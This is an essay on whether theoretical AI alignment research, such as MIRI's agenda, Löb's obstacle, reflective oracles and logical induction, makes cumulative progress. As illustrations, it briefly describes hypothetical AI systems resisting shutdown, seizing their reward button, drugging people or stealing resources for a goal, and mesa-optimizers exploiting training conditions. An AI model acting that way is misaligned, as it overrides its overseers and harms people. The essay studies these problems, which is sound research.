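# Cumulative Progress and Publication in Theoretical AI Alignment Research

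## Theoretical alignment research and what cumulative progress would mean

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial systems that do what their designers intend. Theoretical alignment research is alignment work whose main output is a theorem, a formal model, an impossibility result or a conceptual argument. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they alter a trained model's training or probe its internals, and measure what changes. Theorists define a class of agents and try to show something about every member, including agents nobody has built.

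Theorists want results of that kind because tests cover only the situations someone thought to test. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. In a simulation without radio waves, the algorithm would not have found this solution, and the researchers would have had no warning that it was possible.

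Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a sharper argument about the limits of testing. Suppose that a program is safe if it prints 1 forever and catastrophic if it ever prints 0, and that nobody can read its code. Let BB(L) be the longest that any program of length L prints 1 before printing 0. An observer who wants certainty from watching alone must see BB(L) ones, and BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. They add that the average delay over all programs of length L also grows uncomputably fast, because there are only exponentially many programs to divide by. But one program with a very long delay is enough to raise the average this much, so most faulty programs may still fail early. The argument rules out certainty from testing but leaves open how much testing can reveal about the models that people actually train.

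Several small groups do theoretical work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the first agenda for agent foundations, the branch of the field that studies what agents are and how they should make decisions and reason, including about themselves. MIRI has since changed its strategy more than once. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, looks for formal arguments about what a neural network will do. Academics in neighbouring disciplines also contribute. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, for example, modelled a cooperative game between a person and a machine in which the machine must work out what the person wants. Dovetail is a small independent group working on agent foundations, which Alex Altair described in a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a yearly survey.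 Some of the theory concerns learning more than agency. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is about how training shapes the way a model generalises.

This scatter matters to whether the work accumulates. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that a new organisation, Sequent, aims to bring some of it together in one place. Its founding post, *Sequent*, argues that no large theory organisations exist and that several deep ideas are developing in separate groups. The founders are recruiting, which gives them a reason to say this, but the description fits the list above.

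### The problem lists of 2014 and 2018

MIRI released its agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014 with six supporting papers. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning. The authors chose problems on which progress was possible immediately, that few people were already working on, that were specifically relevant to aligned systems, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already studied it.

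Fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one remained, grouped under six topics. One topic, realistic world-models, concerns an agent that has to form theories of a world that contains it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring a machine by how much diamond exists after it has acted. Diamond is easy to define as an arrangement of atoms, but the machine's model of the world may be a computer program in which nothing is labeled "atom". Scoring the machine requires a way to identify diamond in that program, and no general method exists.

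An example from decision theory is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy will do whatever the agent does and the two could therefore both cooperate. The open problem is to define correct reasoning about the move an agent does not make.

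The example for logical uncertainty is a box with a complicated ball-and-chute machine inside. A person may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design.

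Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. Engineers might verify that a smart military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they couldn't predict every move of an artificial general running a whole war unless they were equally good generals. Trust in such a successor therefore has to rest on something other than predicting everything it will do. This was a remote worry in 2014, when researchers could grant that smarter-than-human machines might be decades away. Clark now discusses AI systems that build growing portions of themselves, and says that being confident in this process will require better alignment techniques.

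The remaining topics are error tolerance and value specification. The test case for error tolerance is a shutdown button. The designers want an agent that switches off when they press the button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. An agent that is generally willing to accept correction in this way is called "corrigible". The example for value specification is a hypothetical system with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its makers wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but they never managed to write that condition down.

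Demski and Garrabrant regrouped these problems in *Embedded Agency*, which first circulated in 2018 and compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He presses buttons, sees a screen, and can hold the whole game in his head. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is in the same position. It considers every computable environment, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simple explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers could contain it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself.

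Her situation raises four subproblems. Decision theory keeps its name, but its central example is now an agent that reasons its way into taking a five-dollar bill when a ten is on offer. Embedded world-models combines logical uncertainty with the older questions about realistic models. Its example is a mapmaker who must draw the route of a road under construction while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately choose a route that makes it wrong. Robust delegation combines Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning. Here the reader takes the machine's place and tries to help a toddler whose wishes rest on a confused idea of the world. Subsystem alignment is the only heading without a counterpart in 2014. In its example, a house-building agent might create a helper that cares only about stairs and builds them at the expense of the house.

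### Four tests of progress

Progress is cumulative when later results depend on earlier ones and researchers solve their stated problems, narrow them, or prove them unsolvable. Four tests help show whether a line of work is cumulative: whether later results reuse it, whether its stated problems get closed, whether someone other than the author has checked it, and whether outsiders use it.

A later result reuses an earlier one when it depends on it, which a citation alone does not show. A rough check is whether the later proof still holds without the earlier result. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. A year later Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to solve the "grain of truth" problem, which is to give the players of a game beliefs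 that do not rule out what the other players really do. Their solution does not work without the oracles. However, Taylor and Fallenstein worked on both results, and reuse by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence of cumulative progress in the field.

According to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, a science in its early stage has no paradigm, meaning no achievement that all practitioners take as the model for further work. Each writer argues the foundations afresh, and rival schools collect results that the others do not need. One way to apply this test is therefore to ask whether a newcomer can start from last year's theorem, which would show real reuse, or must first pick a school, in which case reuse is probably local. Alignment theorists often call their field pre-paradigmatic, sometimes to ask for patience. This is partly reasonable because mature sciences passed through such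 a stage, but some subjects never left it.

Settling a problem counts most as progress when someone else had already written the problem down, and a negative answer counts as much as a positive one. For example, Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements in 2013, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computer could approximate it. Their result ruled out this approach, as Soares and Fallenstein reported a year later.

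Researchers can also restate a problem so that it only seems solved. Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive when changes in its theories led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating when the changes only shielded its core ideas from facts already known. Theorems rarely predict observations, so a comparable test for alignment theory is whether repairing a failed formal definition yields results that the repair was not aimed at. A repair that does this has narrowed the problem, while one that only excludes the awkward case has postponed it.

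A result counts as checked only if another person or a computer program has looked for errors in it and could have found them, so praise alone is not enough. For example, a referee may review the result, a forum reader may post a counterexample, or a program may verify each step of a proof. It is harder to tell whether a conceptual argument has been checked, because two readers may agree that it is convincing without having examined the same claim.

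Use by outsiders guards against a closed circle of friends who cite and check one another's work. The outsider need not be an engineer. If a logician with no interest in AI risk uses a theorem because it answers a question in logic, that is better evidence of progress than its use by a close colleague in alignment research.

### Papers, vocabulary and usefulness

A field can grow without making cumulative progress. The number of papers is the easiest kind of growth to measure, but it is the same whether the papers build on one another or each start from scratch. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition of a yearly survey, and the Shallow Review website gives about 800 links for it, against 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of the rise comes from a more thorough search, which systematically covered a preprint server. For agent foundations, the review lists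 ten papers, with another four on agents that modify themselves. The compilers say that they are not specialists in most of these areas and that they spent about two hours on each entry, so the counts may be inaccurate.

A field can develop a shared vocabulary without solving any of its problems. Demski and Garrabrant themselves call their list largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, a programming term for rearranging code without changing what it does. The refactoring was useful because it showed that problems that had looked separate had a common source, but it didn't solve any of them. The terms are still in use, and *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025) explains agent foundations through topics such as updateless decision theory, bounded rationality and embedded agency. A reader can learn from such an entry what the field discusses, but not whether it has answered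 any of its questions.

Usefulness for today's systems is also a separate matter. Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to defend theory that has no immediate use. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe examined a supposed chess-playing machine and argued that no mechanism could play the game. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper supplied the idea Poe lacked, a tree of possible moves and replies that a machine can search. No computer can build the full tree, but without the concept nobody could say what a practical program is approximating or why a shortcut ought to work.

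The example supports the claim that theory can be valuable before it is usable. Chess is an easier case than alignment, however, because it has complete rules and an undisputed definition of winning, which puts Shannon in Alexei's position. The authors also concede that in many fields the application came first. The example still supports a more limited point, that theorists may build steadily on one another's work for years without helping anyone train a model, while a widely useful training trick may lead to no further theory. The outsider test should therefore not be reduced to whether AI companies use the result.

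### Deconfusion

MIRI measures its success by what it calls deconfusion. In a 2018 research update, Nate Soares describes this as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He acknowledges that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In his view, they are not supposed to, and the gain is being able to write down such a theory at all, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

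Soares uses infinity as his example. A child may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. Soares says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about this than the child. Georg Cantor later compared collections by pairing off their members. If eight new items go in front of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, they take places 1 to 8, and each old number n moves to place n + 8. The enlarged collection still pairs off exactly with the whole numbers, so adding eight has not changed its size. The question about subtraction wrongly assumes a single answer, since taking an infinite collection away from the whole numbers can leave nothing, eight numbers, or infinitely many. An ordinary student can now learn to answer the first question and see the mistake in the second.

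That plainly was progress. But progress is hard to recognise while it is happening, and a feeling of clarity is weak evidence of it, because people also feel clear about things they have got wrong. The infinity case suggests better evidence. There should be a record, from before the change, of people failing to state the question or giving contradictory answers. Afterwards, strangers should be able to learn the new concept from the page and apply it to new cases with the same results. The concept should also rule out things that serious people used to say, preferably including some that its inventors used to say.

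Some items on Soares's list of MIRI's contributions meet this standard better than others. Reflective oracles and logical induction are definite objects. Before logical induction, the 2014 agenda reported that existing proposals for logical probabilities were not fully satisfactory and that it was unclear which properties were even desirable. The list also includes "today's understanding that AI accident risk is important", which is a change of opinion. Soares argues that machine learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only once its main proponents had clarified their own thinking, but rapid advances in machine learning during the same years could have produced the change by themselves.

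He also admits that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, and that he knows of no venue in AI that would publish a paper saying "we used to be confused about this". He says his own academic papers do a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. If so, authors have been leaving out the account of their earlier confusion, which is the only thing that would let a later reader verify the claim that it was resolved. MIRI's decision, announced in the same text, to keep most new results private made outside verification even harder.

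Deconfusion can count as progress when the original confusion is on record and the clarification works for people who never met the person who developed it. It is best understood as a form of closure that resolves a confusion and often leaves a new, well-posed problem. An inquiry into whether deconfusion has occurred should start with reports from the researchers concerned, but those reports cannot settle the question.

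### A theorem nobody uses and a distinction everybody uses

The tests can give different results, as they do for the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. The agent has a score V for its possible actions, and V is an imperfect stand-in for their true value U. Suppose the average error of V is at most c under some probability distribution P over actions, perhaps modelled on what cautious people do. The agent ranks actions by V and then picks at random from the top fraction f, in the proportions that P gives. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under P, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 when f = 0.1 and rises to 1 when f = 0.01, so optimising harder weakens the safety guarantee by a known amount.

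Anyone can check this proof in a few minutes, and it answers an exact question. Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody has said where the trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate c, and that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. If no one ever built on the proof, it would pass on checking, pass in part on closure, and fail on reuse and outside use. It should then count as an addition to the stock of results, but not as evidence that the field accumulates. That judgment should be dated, because a theorem can go unused for a long time before somebody needs it.

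Impossibility results can be useful even if no later proof depends on them. Their main use is to stop people from looking for what has been proved impossible, and a search that nobody undertakes produces no paper to cite the result. A proof like Sawin and Demski's may have been useful in this way, but showing that would require finding researchers who say they changed course because of it.

The opposite case is a distinction that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019. When a training process searches for a good program, it may find one that is itself searching for something. They call the training process the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer, and the two can have different objectives. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction, though the organisms came to want many other things. Alignment researchers of most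 schools now distinguish "outer" alignment, choosing the right training objective, from "inner" alignment, getting a system that really pursues it.

The distinction between outer and inner alignment is very widely used outside the group that introduced it. It can hardly be checked, because a distinction is neither true nor false, and by itself it doesn't settle any open question. It passes the test of reuse if it serves as a premise for conclusions that people could not have stated before, but not if they only use it to classify their concerns. *Embedded Agency* draws at least one such conclusion: even a perfectly chosen training objective would not guarantee a safe system, because conditions after training always differ from those during it, and a capable mesa-optimizer could exploit the difference. The distinction deserves partial credit for this, and would deserve more if someone used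 it to prove a theorem or design an experiment whose outcome could have gone the other way.

### Progress without experiments

An old objection is that none of this can work, because theory without experiments has no feedback loop. One of the first commenters on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the forum post that presented the 2014 paper, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed. The commenter thought that safety and capability would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. An experimenter discovers that an idea is wrong when the model misbehaves, but a theorist can keep elaborating a wrong idea, and colleagues with similar taste may encourage it.

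The reply is that formal work can also show researchers that their expectations are wrong. The five-and-ten problem is the clearest example. An agent that tries to maximise its money must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the five, even though it seems that no valid proof could favour that choice.

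The problem comes from a theorem of Martin Löb's: if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then the system can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it, take the five and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would thus make P true. The agent can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can actually prove P, and it takes the five instead of the ten.

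Researchers could discover the fault without building a robot, and they also found counterexamples to the obvious repairs. One repair is to make the agent slightly uncertain of its own behaviour. The agent may then conclude that it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and avoid a good option because it associates that option with being damaged. Another repair is to force the agent to try each action occasionally at random. Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is a good judge of character. Stealing at random might benefit the applicant because no interviewer could foresee it, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job. What the agent learns from its random trials is therefore wrong for its ordinary behaviour.

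Failed attempts can also lead to a success that is easy to recognise. People tried one device after another to stop a learning agent from seizing control of its own reward button, but the agent could get around each of them. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should judge a plan's predicted outcome by its current measure of value instead of aiming for a high future reading. A plan to tamper with the measure then scores badly, which solves the original problem. A new problem replaced it, since an agent that locates value in human wishes might drug people into wishing for something easier. Because this problem is different from the first, the change roughly meets Lakatos's standard.

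This feedback is limited because a proof can show whether a formal agent has some property, but not whether anything people build will resemble that agent. Soares and Fallenstein partly concede this. They distinguish between knowing exactly what problem a system is meant to solve, which theorists can study at any time, and knowing why a practical system can be expected to solve it, which must wait for the system. By that division, the objector is right about the second kind of understanding, though the excuse for postponing work on it weakens as capable systems appear.

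Counterexamples also depend on agreement about the right answer. The five-and-ten problem works as a counterexample because everyone knows that the agent should take the ten, and people do so without trouble. People disagree about what an agent should do when it faces its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein object that causal reasoning recommends betrayal, while a defender of causal reasoning will say that betrayal is correct and the cooperators are confused. Both sides can do the mathematics without error, but that won't settle whether the case is a counterexample to causal reasoning.

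## Reasoning about oneself and about unproved mathematics

Löb's theorem, which makes the money-seeking agent take the five-dollar bill, also makes it hard for an agent to trust a copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it is willing to build a successor with the same goals and standard of proof, which would in turn be willing to build another, and so on.

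### Why a prover cannot trust its own copy

Suppose a parent agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. Since the parent cannot foresee every move of a smarter successor, it needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that action safe. The parent can check this by reading the successor's code.
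2. If T proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The parent must prove step 2 inside T, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. To have step 2 for every possible action, T would have to prove every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones, and a parent with such a T would approve anything.

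The theorem needs very little, which is why small changes to the logic do not help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the ingredients. Anything T proves, it can prove that it proves. T also knows this about itself, and it knows that it can draw ordinary "if–then" conclusions from its own theorems. The last ingredient is a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then S". Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S", and reason inside T:

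- Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L.
- L states that S follows from exactly that fact, so T proves S.
- By the assumption, S is true.
- So if T proves L, then S. But this is L itself, which means that T has just proved L.
- T can confirm that it has proved L, and it concludes S.

One way out is to give the parent a stronger system, such as T with an added axiom that T's theorems are true. The parent can then trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can only trust something weaker still, and a tower of ten such systems lasts about ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered two constructions that avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an early reply from outside MIRI, each yields an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and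 none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The reply also explains that delegating is harder than acting because an agent has to endorse only one judgement to act, but to delegate it has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make. Designers might avoid part of the problem by forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its own code.

One objection is that practical AI systems are not theorem provers. In notes that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in 2016, a MIRI researcher replied that such systems need not be theorem provers "in any stronger sense than humans are", and that logic was only a tool for studying the problem. Soares and Fallenstein add that many of the same obstacles reappear in early logics that use probabilities in place of proofs, which makes it less likely that the obstacle is an artefact of formal proof. Nobody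 has shown that a trained neural network would run into it.

Logicians can use the obstacle without taking a position on that. *Löb-Safe Logics* applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. A logic of knowledge assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, which is step 2. A logic of belief may assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this is "if I believe S, then S" with a contradiction in place of S, so Löb's argument derives the contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem. This is clear reuse, because without the obstacle the standard logics would not need replacing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the tiling paper alongside work on automated AI scientists, which is weaker evidence of reuse.

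### Leaving the borderline case undecided

Löb's theorem is related to the liar paradox, which MIRI's next results addressed directly. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent and sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is false". In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI announced what it called a loophole, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász and presented in the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

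The four replaced truth with a probability P and slightly relaxed the requirement of perfect self-knowledge. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If G's probability were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so G's probability would be 1. If it were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so G's probability would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so G's probability must be exactly 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to statements giving this value to any number of decimal places, but only probability 1/2 to the statement that it lies below 1/2. The four proved that such a P exists using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a self-consistent solution without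 providing a way to compute it.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) applies the same trick to programs instead of sentences. A program can often predict another by simulating it, but this fails when each depends on the other. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. The program corresponding to the liar sentence queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so neither answer can be right. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is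 the case where a random answer is allowed.

Christiano worked on both papers, and the later one clearly takes its method from the earlier one, though it does not use the 2013 theorem as a step in a proof. The oracle adds a way to treat other players as ordinary parts of an agent's environment. Agents built on it play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and the oracle's coin flips supply the randomness that some equilibria require.

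The dependence becomes strict with the grain-of-truth result. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, provided that each gives some positive probability to what the others really do. A broad class of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find. If the class is all computable strategies, the best response to a mixture of them is not computable, so a player who adopts it is using a strategy to which the others give no probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses the class of everything a machine can compute with a reflective oracle, and proves that the best response to a mixture over this class is also in the class. Players can therefore reason about opponents as powerful as themselves without ruling them out. The result solves a problem that outsiders had posed more than twenty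 years earlier, so it is one of the strongest in the field by the test of closure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the same theorem in a longer treatment.

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Players who satisfy the condition eventually settle close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answer to each question and will eventually stop changing it, though nobody can tell when it has. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that every player must use the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify. In a game where two drivers both do well if they both keep left or both keep right, one oracle may settle on left and another on right. The researchers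 suggest, speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share an oracle. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, are also co-authors of this one.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in multi-agent learning. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent uses a mixture of many possible universes to predict its whole universe, including itself. Some of those possible universes must contain agents that use the same mixture, and nothing guarantees in advance that a consistent mixture exists. The researchers prove that one does, including for the Solomonoff prior, which, like AIXI, gives simpler programs more weight. They acknowledge that reflective oracles solved a similar problem, but they define a new device instead.

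### Prices for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the ball-and-chute machine. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives a mathematical example of the same fault. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating any digits of π.

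Their alternative is a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence, and a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% chance of being true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

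Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute each day in time polynomial in n, so the time allowed grows as the days pass, but not exponentially. Its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. This condition handles the liar sentence χ, "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, there would be no price at which the trader did nothing. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can post that price. Continuity blurs the boundary at 50 cents, much as the 2013 and 2015 results blurred theirs.

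A "world" is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds still possible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a trader profits even though none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. The market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. The trader buys ten shares of each for $5 in total.

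| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both false | $0 | −$5 |
| Only φ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| φ and ψ both true | $20 | +$15 |

Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the case in the first row is no longer possible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world.

A small extension shows how this pressure corrects the prices. Suppose a trader waits until "φ or ψ" has appeared and then, every day, buys s shares of each sentence, where s is the amount by which the two prices together fall short of $1. The order is continuous because it shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes. At prices of 20 and 30 cents, s is 0.5, so the trader pays 25 cents for shares worth at least 50 cents. In general, it gains at least s² dollars a day. If the gap stayed at 0.5, these gains would grow without limit. In a market that nobody can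 exploit, the total must stay finite, so s must approach zero. The two probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1 in the limit, even though the prices may never settle which sentence is true.

The central theorem is that some program generates prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Each day the program adds a few more traders, limits what each can lose, and merges their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices exist because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices.

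### What an inexploitable market knows

Most of the paper's other theorems also show that if the market lacked some good property, a trader could get rich. For example, the price of each sentence must settle, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also form a consistent probability distribution, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.

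A program could easily achieve much of a logical inductor's behaviour in the limit by assigning probability 0 to every sentence and raising it to 1 when somebody proves the sentence. A logical inductor also recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, but checking it means running the program. For all large enough n, the inductor assigns a high probability to the nth claim by day n, even if the run would finish much later. "Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

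When no pattern can be found quickly, the market relies on frequencies. For example, it assigns about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, if the digits are hard to predict. It is also well calibrated in the sense that if it repeatedly assigns about 80% to a sequence of sentences, then about 80% of them are true, provided that the frequency converges. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence where it doesn't. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. Assigning 50% to each sentence is correct, but after a long block of true sentences, far more than half of the sentences so far are true.

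They also prove that a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. This result returns to the problem raised by Löb's theorem, that a formal system cannot in general endorse its own proofs. A reasoner that uses probabilities can still place a good deal of trust in its own future thinking. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) count this self-trust among the main consequences of the criterion, along with the ability to learn about the physical world given enough time to think.

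The 2016 paper collects seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, several of which go back to work by I. J. Good, Haim Gaifman, Ian Hacking and Leonard Savage between 1950 and 1967. Logical induction has twelve of them. It was designed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real, since it wasn't fitted to each property separately. One of the remaining five is that a reasoner's belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all the law's instances. No computable method can combine this with consistent beliefs in the limit, and Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof from 2013 rules out even weaker combinations. In this case an impossibility result did help later researchers decide which property to give up.

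The other missing properties matter more for anyone hoping to use the theory. The algorithm is extremely wasteful and has no way to decide which questions are worth computing time. Its guarantees hold eventually, but with poor bounds on how long that takes. A market's beliefs could remain foolish for longer than the age of the universe and still satisfy every theorem. Its authors call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also does not choose actions, and Demski and Garrabrant cite a 2017 post by Garrabrant entitled "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory".

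People outside the original group have still used logical induction, and one expert's review of the paper later changed a funder's mind about MIRI. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and examines why it is more than a bet on what somebody will prove. If shares paid out only on proof, shares in an undecidable sentence and in its negation would both be worthless. Logical induction values shares in every world that is still possible, so the two probabilities add up to 1. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups it with a later theory, the boundedly rational inductive agent, in which traders bid for the right to make a decision. The later theory keeps the market and supplies part of what logical induction lacks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians,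 proposes putting a price on the claim that an opponent will cooperate, whereas earlier programs relied on Löb's theorem and needed a finished proof.

### Learning without a true hypothesis

In August 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began a series of forum posts on a different problem, using an approach they call infra-Bayesianism. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent like Emmy cannot expect this, because she is too small to hold an exact description of her world. Reflective oracles address one version of the problem by using an imaginary device to enlarge the class of hypotheses, while Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to describe the world incompletely.

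In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. Suppose a machine pays a dollar for pressing the left button on even-numbered rounds, but its behavior on odd rounds is too complicated for the agent to model. The agent can adopt the hypothesis "left pays on even rounds", which is the set of all distributions consistent with that claim. It can then secure an average of at least 50 cents a round without understanding the odd rounds.

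This makes the agent pessimistic. If one lever wins with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 and another wins with probability exactly 0.5, the agent pulls the second, even if the first nearly always does better. Statisticians have studied the basic idea of using sets of distributions for decades under the name of imprecise probability, and the recent papers cite that literature. Kosoy and Appel needed to add an account of how such an agent learns.

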